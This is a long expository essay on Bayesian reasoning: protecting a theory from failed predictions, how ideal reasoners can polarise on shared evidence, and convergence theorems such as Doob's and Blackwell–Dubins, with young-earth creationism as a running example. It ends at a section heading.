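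Astronomers knew that the moon was gradually speeding up. When Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, astronomers took it as a great triumph for the theory. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and once it was corrected, the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. It looks like a double standard, since the same observation had counted heavily for the theory and then hardly counted against it.

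Dorling estimated what an astronomer of the time would have believed before hearing of either calculation. Call Newton's theory T and the assumption about tidal friction H. Dorling gave T a credence of 0.9 and H a credence of 0.6. The important estimate concerns Newton's rivals. Most of them couldn't explain the moon's speeding up either, and Dorling put only 2% of the credence in rivals on theories that could. The calculation then goes like this:

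1. If T is true, the observation requires H to be false, which has a probability of 0.4.
2. If T is false, either H is false (0.4) or H is true and the right theory is one of the few that predict the effect (0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012). Together these come to 0.412.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.412, or about 0.97.

(Dorling also considers how closely the observation had to match, but this multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and so cancels.) The odds on Newton fall from 9 to about 8.7, which lowers credence in Newton from 0.9 to 0.897. Credence in H falls from 0.6 to about 0.003.

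The closeness of the match does matter when a prediction succeeds. Dorling estimated a chance of about 1 in 20 of getting the direction of the effect right and its size right to within 10%. If Laplace's calculation had been correct, it would therefore have raised the odds on Newton's theory by a factor of roughly 20. An astronomer could follow the same rule in both cases and still gain much more confidence from the success than they lost from the failure.

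Dorling argues that the astronomers would still look reasonable on quite different numbers. An astronomer who started out 99% sure of H, and so surer of H than of Newton, should still have ended up 75% sure of Newton and about 17% sure of H. The result does depend on the 2%. Starting from Dorling's original figures, credence in Newton would have dropped to 78% if every rival had predicted the speeding up.

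Dorling's case of the astronomers is a poor model for defending a young earth. The astronomers could reasonably explain away the contrary evidence because nobody else had a better explanation. Dorling contrasts them with Marxists, who had predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Nearly every rival theory led people to expect living standards to rise, so when they did, it counted heavily against Marx's theory, however its defenders accounted for it. The believer in a young earth is in a similar position, because the main rival theory readily explains why isotopes look old.

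A failed prediction can even strengthen a theory. Physicists once explained magnetism by tiny circulating electric currents, and the Einstein–de Haas experiment tested a prediction of that theory. The prediction was off by a factor of two. But any effect of that kind would have been very surprising without the currents, so physicists rightly took the result as strong confirmation and attributed the discrepancy to an unknown cause. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

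### When is it right to protect a belief?

Michael Strevens proposed a general formula in 2001 for how much a failed prediction should lower credence in a theory. For a theory h, an auxiliary a and data d that contradict the two together, it is:

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Conditionalising gives this formula when the reasoner learns only that h and a are not both true. For the rock the result is 0.18 / 0.28, or 0.64, as before. For the moon it is 0.36 / 0.46, or 0.78, which is lower than Dorling's 0.897 because the formula leaves out the difficulty that the moon posed for Newton's rivals.

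Strevens knew about this limitation. The formula holds only if the data affect the theory solely by ruling out the combination. The psychologist Samuel Gershman, who relies on the formula, says that exceptions are probably rare, but Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued in 2005 that the assumption is much stronger than it looks. Dorling's example, the best-known case in this literature, supports them because it is an exception. It is safer to treat the formula as measuring one part of the evidence's effect. The rest depends on how well the rivals predict the evidence.

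*How to never be wrong* (Gershman 2018) uses the formula to explain why people's beliefs survive so much contrary evidence. Protecting a central belief is right when the reasoner starts out more confident in it than in the auxiliary, and whatever replaces the auxiliary makes the contrary observation highly probable. If decay rates could have changed in dozens of ways, and only a few of those would have produced the isotopes in this rock, then "the rates changed" doesn't make the measurement very probable. If the probability of the measurement given D without A is 0.1 instead of 0.5, credence in D falls to 0.26 after a single rock.

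Gershman argues that people tend to meet the second condition because they expect hidden causes to be few and reliable. In one experiment, people chose between two mines in search of gold. The researchers told some of them that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and others that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. Rocks are weaker evidence of a bad mine when a bandit might have put them there. Accordingly, players learned more from disappointments in the tycoon's version than in the bandit's.

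This doesn't show that human stubbornness is generally rational, and Gershman doesn't say it is. When psychologists measure people's priors and likelihoods and compare their conclusions with Bayes' theorem, they usually find that people use both but weight them wrongly. Mandelbaum goes further, arguing that people acquire and change beliefs in ways that look less like Bayesian reasoning than like a psychological immune system. Gershman and Mandelbaum could each be right about different beliefs. For the question about ideal reasoners, it is enough that conditionalising with certain priors requires keeping a central belief after a failed prediction.

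### One excuse after another

A believer in a young earth has to explain more than the isotopes in rocks. Suppose that layers of polar ice that look annual, and light from distant galaxies, each conflict with D in the same way as the isotopes but through a different auxiliary hypothesis. For each of the three observations, the believer needs a new excuse that had a probability of 0.2, independent of the others. The odds on D fall from 9 to 1.8, then to 0.36, then to 0.072. The believer's credence in D therefore falls from 0.9 to less than 0.07, even though none of the excuses is far-fetched.

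Conspiracy theories have this problem. Gershman gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why the number of Jews in Europe fell by six million during the war. If they say the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration statistics don't show it, and if they say the statistics are false, they have to explain why anyone falsified them. An ideal reasoner multiplies the probabilities of these explanations together. Someone who considers each one separately and finds it just about believable may never notice how small the product is.

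The believer would do better with one excuse that covers everything. Let X be the hypothesis that the world was made to look exactly as R says it should, as in Gosse's *Omphalos*, and suppose the reasoner gives X a probability of 0.01 if D is true. If D is true but X is false, the separate excuses are still needed. The table compares the odds on D with and without X, with the credence in brackets.

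| Contrary observations | Separate excuses only | With X as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 (0.90) | 9 (0.90) |
| 1 | 1.8 (0.64) | 1.87 (0.65) |
| 2 | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.45 (0.31) |
| 3 | 0.072 (0.07) | 0.16 (0.14) |
| 5 | 0.003 (0.003) | 0.093 (0.085) |
| 10 | 0.0000009 | 0.090 (0.083) |

At first X hardly makes a difference. But after the third observation, the separate excuses have divided the doctrine's odds by 125, while X divides them by only 100 however many observations there are. As with Gosse's theory, no evidence can change the odds of "D with X" against R, which stay at 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The odds on D as a whole can therefore never fall below 0.09, a credence of about 0.08.

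So the doctrine loses probability only once for a general excuse, and nothing can refute the excuse afterwards. But how much credence the doctrine keeps, given the same rocks, depends on the prior. If the reasoner had given X a probability of one half on D, the odds could not have fallen below 4.5, and the doctrine would have kept a credence of at least 0.82. If that probability had been one in a million, the doctrine would have kept a credence of less than one in 100,000.

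The young-earth doctrine also changes as contrary evidence comes in. At the start, only 1% of the reasoner's credence in a young earth was in one made to look old. That share rises to 56% after three contrary observations and 97% after five. By then the reasoner hardly expects the rocks to show that the earth is young, even if it is.

The 0.01 also has to be in the prior before the evidence arrives, a restriction that matters more for people than for ideal reasoners. Someone who thinks of X only after losing the argument about the isotopes can't give it whatever probability would rescue the doctrine. They have to ask how plausible X would have seemed beforehand.

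### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

Sceptics have general excuses too. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed one in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook. According to a published report, Gloria Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time, and got 9,410 right. Luck alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of about 77.

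If luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, the data would settle the matter. They favour telepathy so strongly that even Jaynes's prior probability for extrasensory perception, about one in ten billion, makes no practical difference. Someone who started out more sympathetic would end up with a credence in telepathy that has more than a hundred nines after the decimal point. Yet Jaynes was not convinced, because such a report could come about in other ways. Somebody might have kept the records badly or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have made everything up. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even when they are innocent mistakes, and each could produce the published figures as easily as real telepathy could.

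Suppose that Jaynes's credence in deception was one in a million before he read the report. The report makes luck too improbable to matter but leaves the odds of deception to telepathy at 10,000 to 1, so Jaynes ends up 99.99% sure of deception. His credence in telepathy rises from one in ten billion to one in ten thousand, but a larger experiment of the same kind could not raise it further, because more impressive figures would only make luck even less credible.

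Suppose another reader gave telepathy a prior of one in a thousand and deception one in a million. This reader ends up 99.9% sure that Mrs Stewart is telepathic. Before opening the report, both readers thought luck would almost certainly explain her score. Afterwards, each is almost certain of an explanation that the other almost entirely rejects, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

A result can also be so good that it lowers credence in telepathy. Dorling imagines someone who correctly guesses a thousand playing cards in a row. Believers in extrasensory perception usually describe it as a delicate ability that depends on the right psychological conditions, so they shouldn't expect a perfect score, but a cheat could easily get one. The perfect score is therefore more probable if the believers are wrong.

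Reports of miracles raise the same issue. Hume argued that testimony could never outweigh the evidence for the laws of nature. But according to Gershman, philosophers including John Earman and Richard Swinburne have pointed out that even unreliable witnesses can provide strong evidence if there are enough of them. Six independent witnesses, each ten times as likely to report a miracle if it happened as if it did not, would bring odds of a million to one against it to even. But the witnesses might not be independent. If they all copied a single story, that would explain all their reports at once, just as deception would explain all of Mrs Stewart's guesses. A believer can explain away scientific evidence in a similar way, by saying that God might have reasons nobody understands for making the world look as it does. In either case, how well the explanation works depends on how much credence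 it had beforehand.

But people can test for deception, which they can't do for the hypothesis that the world was made to look old. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. A fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other French scientists could examine, and Laplace was among those who changed their minds. Jaynes was once the one people doubted. He and a student claimed an enormous improvement in a method of analysing signals, and at first nobody believed them. They gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, and the method caught on. Evidence that a fraud could not easily produce raises the limit on how strongly people can believe a claim.

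### Moving apart on the same evidence

The two readers of the telepathy report both became more confident in telepathy, but their opinions moved further apart. The same evidence can also move two ideal reasoners in opposite directions. Jaynes discussed this possibility in a passage that *Converging and diverging views* (Stults, 2009) reproduces. He considered two people with different background information who receive the same mixture of favourable and unfavourable data. Their opinions are not guaranteed to converge on finite evidence, although some writers had thought convergence too obvious to need proof. Whether they converge on unlimited evidence is a separate question.

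Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, work out when the same data can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If there are only two hypotheses, and the two people agree on how probable the data are under each, both must raise their credence in the hypothesis that makes the data more probable, however much their priors differ. To move in opposite directions, they need to disagree about something else that affects what the data mean.

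In one of their examples, Alice and Bob are deciding whether to promote Carol, whose résumé says that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. If the directory is reputable, it lists 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified ones. If it is disreputable, an unqualified person has a 50% chance of citing it to pad a résumé, and a qualified person has a 10% chance. Alice and Bob agree on these figures, but Alice is 90% sure the directory is reputable and Bob is only 10% sure. Alice starts with a credence of 0.6 that Carol is qualified, and the listing raises it to 0.90, while Bob starts at 0.4 and the same listing lowers his credence to 0.21.

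Another of Jern and colleagues' examples is about religion. Alice thinks we probably live in a Christian universe, where Jesus is probably divine and his followers can expect persecution. Bob thinks the universe is probably secular, and that if Jesus were divine, his followers would probably enjoy protection. Both then learn that Christians are persecuted. In Jern and colleagues' figures, Alice starts by giving the Christian universe a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1. After the news, Alice's credence that Jesus is divine rises from 0.82 to 0.87, while Bob's falls from 0.18 to 0.14. They agree completely on what each kind of universe would be like and disagree only about which kind they live in.

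Jern and colleagues examined all seven ways of connecting a hypothesis, some data and one further factor in which the data come last. Three of them allow two people's beliefs to move apart, and the same three allow them to move towards each other from opposite sides. The other four allow neither, although psychologists have often treated moving together as rational and moving apart as irrational.

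In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side became more convinced of its original view. Many psychologists took this as proof of irrationality, but Gershman explains that it could also happen if the participants suspected researchers of bending their results. Reading an unwelcome study could then strengthen that suspicion instead of changing their opinion. We can't tell from the experiment alone which explanation is right.

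### Can a reasoner expect to be persuaded?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that ideal reasoners can disagree persistently and move apart. But in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he argues that standard Bayesian models can't explain why, in real polarisation, people can often tell in advance which way their opinions will go.

An ideal reasoner can't do that, because its present credence is the probability-weighted average of the credences it might have later. This rule, which mathematicians call the martingale property, also stopped Flew's explorer from citing the flowers as evidence. If the reasoner expected its credence to rise, it would already have reason to raise it. In Dorst's example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 60%. Heads would lower the credence that the coin is fair from 50% to 41.7%,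 and tails would raise it to 62.5%. The average is 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5%, which is 50%, the same as the starting credence.

Dorst then describes Nathan, an American who has no political opinions but will soon form some. Nathan gives "abortion is wrong" and "guns increase safety" a probability of one half each. He sees no connection between them, so he also gives one half to the claim that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people accept both claims or reject both. Say he thinks there is at least a 40% chance each that he will become 70% confident that both are true and that he will become 70% confident that both are false. Then he should expect his credence that they are either both true or both false to average at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. His current credence is 0.5, so he has broken the rule.

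Nathan might answer that he should have seen a connection all along, since if one party is right about abortion it may well be right about guns. Dorst has a more general argument to meet this reply. It uses covariance, a measure of how far two things tend to go together. If the rule held for every claim, then:

covariance of the claims now = expected covariance of the claims later + covariance of the later credences

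Nathan has no reason to expect that he will see the two claims as more opposed than he does now, so the first term on the right is at least as large as the left side. He also expects his later opinions on the two claims to be positively correlated, so the last term is positive. The right side is then larger than the left, which is impossible. Nathan must therefore break the rule somewhere, whatever connection he sees between the claims at the start.

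The rule excludes only polarisation in which a reasoner, judging by its present credences, expects its later confidence in a claim to be higher or lower on average than it is now. It allows disagreement to last or grow, and it allows Alice and Bob to move in opposite directions over Carol's résumé. It also allows other people to predict how a reasoner's confidence will change, since they may know what evidence is coming.

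A reasoner may even be nearly certain that its credence will rise. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 in a doctrine that is sure to pass some test if true and has a 50% chance of passing if false. The reasoner is 95% sure that the doctrine will pass, which would raise its credence to about 0.95. There is a 5% chance that the doctrine will fail and its credence will drop to zero, so its expected credence is still 0.9.

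Dorst thinks that people like Nathan may still be rational, because they can reasonably be unsure what the rational opinion is. This defence does not apply to an ideal reasoner that knows its own credences and knows that it will conditionalise on whatever it learns.

The rule also applies to the believer with the rock. Before the measurement, there was an 86% chance that the rock would not show the awkward isotopes, which would have raised the credence in a young earth from 0.9 to 0.94. There was a 14% chance that it would show them, which would have lowered the credence to 0.64. The average, weighted by these chances, is again 0.9. But a believer who accepts the increase when the rock looks young, and blames the decay rates and stays at 0.9 when it looks old, has an expected credence of 0.936 before the measurement.

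## Does enough shared evidence force agreement?

Two ideal reasoners can move further apart for a while on the same evidence, but enough of it often brings them together. Suppose Anna and Ben are watching tosses of a bent coin. Anna expects it to land heads 90% of the time, and Ben expects 10%. Anna reasons as if she had already seen 18 heads and 2 tails, and Ben as if he had seen 2 heads and 18 tails. To forecast the next toss, each of them adds the real results to the imaginary ones and calculates the proportion of heads, which is exactly what conditionalising requires for priors of this kind, known as beta priors.

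Suppose that half the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Anna's forecast of heads | Ben's forecast of heads | Anna's credence that the coin favours heads | Ben's credence that it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 23.3% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 56.7% | 43.3% | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 50.08% | 49.92% | 56% | 44% |

After n tosses with h heads, Anna's forecast is (18 + h) / (20 + n) and Ben's is (2 + h) / (20 + n). The gap between them is 16 / (20 + n), whatever the results. It starts at 80 percentage points and shrinks to less than 0.2 points after 10,000 tosses.

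The two reasoners take longer to agree on whether the coin favours heads at all, because a coin that keeps landing heads half the time is on the boundary between favouring heads and not favouring them. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, both would already be more than 99.99% sure that it favours heads.

Anna and Ben each give probability zero to any exact bias, such as 0.5, but they can still converge on the right one. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) cites David Freedman's 1963 theorem about coins, dice and other processes with finitely many outcomes. It shows that a reasoner can count on converging on the true chances as long as its prior gives some probability to every range of values around them, however narrow. But someone certain from the start that the coin lands heads a third of the time will learn nothing about its bias from the tosses.

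### Convergence to the truth

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a much more general result. Imagine an endless stream of observations and a hypothesis H about it, such that anyone who saw the whole stream would know whether H is true. An ideal reasoner conditionalises on the observations as they arrive. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, give the theorem in a form that amounts to this:

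P(the credence in H tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1

The theorem assumes that P, the reasoner's own prior, is countably additive. This means that if you split a possibility into an endless list of mutually exclusive parts, the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

The easiest version to follow, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, covers a reasoner choosing among a few hypotheses on the basis of independent observations. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds that it favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the coin does favour heads, 300 tosses will produce about 200 heads and 100 tails, a net gain of about 100 doublings. Enough tosses will therefore outweigh any prior that gives this hypothesis a probability above zero. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc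 Snir proved a version for hypotheses written in a formal language, provided the evidence is rich enough to distinguish between the possible worlds.

Doob's theorem doesn't need independent observations or a short list of hypotheses. One way to prove it takes two steps:

1. **The credence settles down.** Let a trader buy and sell a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, always at a price equal to the reasoner's current credence. The trader buys when the price drops below 40 cents and sells when it rises above 60 cents. Each completed trade earns at least 20 cents, and the trader can lose at most 40 cents on a ticket still unsold. But the reasoner's present credence is the average of the credences it might have later, so by its own reckoning no trading plan has an expected profit. The expected number of completed trades therefore can't be more than two, and the probability of infinitely many is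 zero. The same goes for any other pair of prices, so the credence can't swing back and forth forever.
2. **It settles on the truth.** Since the whole stream determines whether H is true, some claim A about a finite number of observations comes very close to H. Choose A so that there is less than one chance in 1,000 that one of the two is true and the other false. Once those observations are in, the reasoner knows whether A is true, and its credence in H will on average be within 2/1,000 of the truth. A could have been as close to H as we liked, so the only limit left for the credence is the truth itself.

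### Merging of opinions

Two reasoners who both reach the truth about H agree about H. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result that covers every claim about the stream at once. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives the two definitions the result relies on.

The distance between two credence functions P and Q is the largest difference between their credences in any single claim:

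d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all claims A

The distance between two reasoners is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same claim (strictly, the smallest number that no such difference exceeds). A distance of 0 means complete agreement. The distance is 1 if one reasoner is certain of something to which the other gives probability 0. Anna and Ben disagree most about whether the coin favours heads, so the distance between them is their difference on that question. It falls from almost 1 to about 0.13 over 10,000 tosses. A million tosses, half of them heads, would bring it down to about 0.013.

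P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if P gives positive probability only to events to which Q also does. The theorem is then:

Suppose two reasoners with priors P and Q conditionalise on the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every claim they have credences about. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then P assigns probability 1 to the distance between their updated credences shrinking to zero.

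The coin shows why this works. Anna's prior probability for a bias of about 0.6 was roughly 657 times Ben's, and for a bias of 0.6001 it was about 661 times Ben's. If the coin keeps landing heads 60% of the time, the evidence eventually leaves only biases extremely close to 0.6, and over that narrow range the two priors differ by almost the same factor. Each reasoner's credences have to sum to 1, so a common factor cancels. In the general case, absolute continuity guarantees such a factor for each possible stream, and a version of Doob's theorem implies that the evidence will eventually determine its value.

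The condition is easy to violate. Suppose Clara gives a 30% credence to the coin being exactly fair and otherwise agrees with Anna, who gives exact fairness no probability. If the coin is in fact fair, Clara will become nearly certain of it while Anna's credence stays at zero. Nielsen and Stewart proved a law that covers such cases. Any prior P splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part that gives probability 1 to something Q gives probability 0. If the first part has weight δ, and no finite run of evidence is possible for P but impossible for Q, then:

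P(the distance tends to 0) = δ, and P(the distance tends to 1) = 1 − δ

Clara's δ with respect to Anna is 0.7, so she thinks there is a 70% chance that they will end up agreeing about everything and a 30% chance that they will end up as far apart as possible on at least one claim. She gives zero probability to anything in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6. Nielsen and Stewart call this the Bayesian consensus-or-polarization law.

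The polarization here is less serious than it sounds. If the coin is fair, Anna and Clara will both give heads on the next toss a probability very close to 50%, and they will agree almost as closely about the next hundred tosses. They remain opposed only about whether the long-run proportion of heads is exactly one half, which no finite number of tosses could reveal.

Oddly, two people can both apply the theorem correctly and still disagree about whether they will ever agree. Suppose one is certain that the earth is young, while the other, a geologist, gives that a 1% credence. They agree about what each hypothesis predicts, and an endless stream of observations would settle the matter. The believer's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the geologist's, so the believer gives probability 1 to the geologist eventually coming to agree. The geologist gives eventual agreement a 1% chance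 and expects permanent disagreement.

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. The condition also doesn't measure how much two people disagree. It can hold when one gives a claim probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, but it fails if one gives it 0 and the other one in a million. When there are uncountably many possibilities, as with the exact bias of a coin, every prior must give some of them probability zero, and there is no prior with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous. Universal priors, which give some weight to every hypothesis a computer can express, are a partial solution. John Earman suggested that agreeing about what gets probability zero may be part of what makes a group a scientific community. If so, the theorem can't explain how people come to be in the same community.

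### No deadline

Neither theorem sets a general limit on how long agreement takes, because for any number of tosses, some priors would still leave two people's forecasts far apart. Suppose Anna and Ben kept their starting forecasts but reasoned as if they had each already seen 20 million tosses instead of 20. After 10,000 real tosses, their forecasts would still be almost 80 points apart, and it would take about 1.6 billion tosses to bring them within one point.

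Consider a prophecy that some unmistakable event will happen, with no date attached. A reasoner gives the prophecy a credence of 0.9. It thinks that if the event is coming, there is a 1/2 chance of having to wait more than 1,000 years, a 1/3 chance of more than 2,000, a 1/4 chance of more than 3,000, and so on. After 2,000 years in which nothing has happened, its credence is

(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1) = 0.75

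If the event never happens, the reasoner's credence will fall to about 8% after 100,000 years and tend to zero, as Doob's theorem leads the reasoner to expect. But a reasoner who is still 75% confident after 2,000 years hasn't made a mistake.

### Whose probability is it?

Doob's "with probability 1" is also weaker than it sounds, because the probability is the reasoner's own. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that the theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it.

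Gong and colleagues give an example of a reasoner who stays certain of something false however much evidence arrives. Many ordinary priors for a coin treat the order of the tosses as irrelevant. Anyone with such a prior is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at some value in the long run. But suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails 10 times, then heads 100 times, then tails 1,000 times, and so on. The proportion of heads swings between about 9% and 91% forever, yet the reasoner stays certain that it will settle. Gong and colleagues call a stream deceptive if it leads a reasoner towards certainty in something false. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because the reasoner gave all such streams a combined probability of zero.

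When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, even a prior that seems open-minded can lead a reasoner to a false hypothesis. Belot describes Freedman's proof that, for any two hypotheses about the chances, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true one yet concentrates on the false one as evidence accumulates. Other priors reliably find the truth in these problems, but a reasoner has to choose one of them.

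In 1963, Edwards, Lindman and Savage considered the theorems something for Bayesians to be proud of, calling the merging of opinions "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* describes Brian Skyrms's defence of the theorems on different grounds. Skyrms thinks it is out of place to ask a Bayesian why the real world couldn't be one of the streams with probability zero, because that probability is the Bayesian's own degree of belief. So someone with coherent credences can't consistently be a sceptic about learning from experience.

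Belot thinks this confidence is a defect. Suppose a reasoner watches a lamp that either flashes or doesn't each day, and wants to know whether the flashes will ever stop for good. No finite record settles this, since a lamp that has been dark for a century might flash tomorrow. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, whatever the reasoner has seen so far, some further data would bring the reasoner's credence in "yes" to at least one half and other data would bring it below one half.

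Even if a lamp never stops flashing for good, an open-minded reasoner can keep changing its mind forever about whether the flashes have stopped. A long enough dark spell makes the reasoner think they probably have. A burst of flashes then makes it think they probably haven't, and a longer dark spell changes its mind again.

Belot shows that such streams are typical in a sense from topology that can be described as a game. Two players build an endless record of the lamp by taking turns to add a finite block of days. The first player tries to give the finished record some property, and the second tries to prevent this. If the second player has a strategy that always works, records with the property are atypical, or "meagre", and records without it are typical. Suppose the property is that the reasoner eventually stops changing its mind. On every turn, the second player adds data that bring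 the reasoner's credence to at least one half and then data that bring it below one half. Open-mindedness guarantees that such data exist whatever the first player does, so records that make the reasoner keep changing its mind forever are typical.

The reasoner still gives them a probability of zero, because Doob's theorem applies to its prior too. Belot argues that a person could sensibly adopt this prior and still think there is some chance that they will fail to converge to the truth, a combination Bayesianism forbids. He also points out that a physicist unsure whether a system is chaotic or just has a very long, complicated cycle could have good reason not to let any finite record settle the matter, which counts against banning open-minded priors to avoid the problem.

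Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that topology deals with closeness and probability with rational belief, and that there is no reason to expect a general principle linking the two. An example that Belot suggested to Nielsen and Stewart helps Huttegger's case. If you toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will tend to one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which this happens are topologically atypical. In topologically typical sequences, the proportion swings forever between values arbitrarily close to 0 and values arbitrarily close to 1. Anyone who used topological typicality as a guide to what to expect would have to expect these swings from a fair coin.

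But Belot may not need typicality to guide what everyone should expect. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, argue that other philosophers have misread his argument as requiring modesty, when it only requires that modesty be permissible. They compare it to Bruno de Finetti's argument about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. It seems reasonable that such a lottery could be fair. But countable additivity requires the tickets' probabilities to add up to one, and they add up to infinity if every ticket has the same positive probability, or to zero if every ticket has probability zero. Countable additivity therefore rules out a fair lottery, which de Finetti took as a reason not to require it.

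Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, answers Belot in the same way, by dropping countable additivity. Doob's theorem depends on that assumption, and a coherent reasoner who doesn't satisfy it can give positive probability to never reaching the truth. Nielsen and Stewart extended the reply by proving that some priors that aren't countably additive give positive probability to failure whenever failure is typical. For any countably additive prior, they can construct one of these that assigns the same probability to every finite run of observations.

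Gong and colleagues deny that these priors are modest. In Elga's example, the reasoner gives probability 1 to becoming more and more certain of a falsehood. It grows certain anyway as the evidence comes in, and acts accordingly, so its original doubts about itself never affect what it does. Some of Nielsen and Stewart's priors give probability 1 to every typical set. A reasoner with such a prior is certain, before the first toss, that the proportion of heads will swing between near 0 and near 1 forever, and nothing it observes can change its mind. This seems more dogmatic than what Belot complained about. Without countable additivity, a reasoner can coherently expect to fail, but in these examples expecting it doesn't help.

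Zaffora Blando finds that the extent of Belot's problem depends on how complicated the question is. She considers a reasoner whose prior gives positive probability to every finite run of observations.

| Kind of question | Example | Where the reasoner reaches the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of observations settles it | Will the lamp flash in the next 100 days? | On every stream |
| A finite number of observations could prove it true, or could prove it false | Will the lamp ever flash? | On typical streams |
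| More complicated | Will the lamp flash only finitely often? | For some questions of this kind, only on atypical streams |

The undated prophecy belongs in the second row, since the event would prove it true. Most disputes about dates and causes are also closer to the first two rows than to the lamp that may or may not flash forever. So Belot's argument is a serious difficulty for the claim that Bayesian reasoners should always expect to reach the truth, but it gives little support to someone who wants to keep believing in a young earth.

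### Claims that no evidence settles

Both theorems are about claims that the whole stream of evidence would settle. Belot describes a reasoner who hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to work out whether it favours heads or tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias, but they will never reveal the denomination if it makes no difference to how the coin lands.

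Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, derives what happens to credences in such cases from Doob's theorem. Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses, and the reasoner receives an endless series of independent observations of the same kind. Let Γ be the set of hypotheses that give every observation the same probability as the true one does. With probability 1, the credence in each hypothesis θ in Γ tends to

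P(θ) / P(Γ)

and the credence in everything else tends to zero. So the evidence eliminates every hypothesis that predicts something different from the truth, and divides the credence among the survivors in the same proportions as the prior did.

Gosse's theory falls in this gap, so the reasoner who thought an old earth ten times as probable as Gosse's theory stayed about 9% confident that the earth is young, while a reasoner who thought Gosse's theory ten times as probable as an old earth stayed about 91% confident. They began less than one point apart, at 99.0% and 99.9%, and ended up about 82 points apart after seeing the same evidence and making no mistakes. Neither started with a credence of 0 or 1 in any of the hypotheses. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still applies to everything the two reasoners could observe, so they will agree about what future fossils will look like and disagree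 only about whether the animals ever lived.

In this example both reasoners become less confident in a young earth, though by very different amounts. Danenberg shows that unlimited shared evidence can also move people permanently in opposite directions, and on several issues at once. Suppose two people disagree about whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. These are their credences:

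| Best policies | Left-leaning reasoner | Right-leaning reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Liberal on the economy only | 25% | 25% |
| Liberal on immigration only | 25% | 25% |
| Conservative on both | 12.5% | 37.5% |

They then learn that the same side is right on both issues, but not which side. This rules out the two mixed possibilities. On each issue, the left-leaning reasoner's credence that the liberal policy is best rises from 62.5% to 75%, while the right-leaning reasoner's falls from 37.5% to 25%. If no further evidence can distinguish the two remaining possibilities, their credences will stay there. With two issues and two options on each, only this kind of information can have such a lasting effect on both issues.

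Evidence can polarise ideal reasoners only to a limited extent. Both of these reasoners became more confident that conservative policies are best on both issues, one going from 12.5% to 25% and the other from 37.5% to 75%. This was unavoidable, because unlimited evidence makes everyone more confident in every hypothesis it doesn't rule out. A single piece of evidence can push two people in opposite directions even about a combined claim like this one, but only if it is more probable on some of the hypotheses than on others. In Danenberg's construction, an endless supply of such evidence would reveal the truth.

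The most extreme kind of polarisation is impossible, even temporarily. The left-leaning reasoner would have to become more confident in "liberal on both" and less confident in "conservative on both", while the right-leaning reasoner did the opposite. The left-leaning reasoner's change requires the evidence to be more probable if liberal policies are best on both issues than if conservative policies are, and the right-leaning reasoner's change requires it to be less probable. Both can't be true, because the two reasoners agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

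Unlimited evidence also supports Gosse's theory that God created the world recently with the fossils already in place. For both of the reasoners who disagreed about this theory, the rocks raise its probability by exactly the same factor as they raise the probability of an old earth.

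## Does a preference for simplicity settle where to start?

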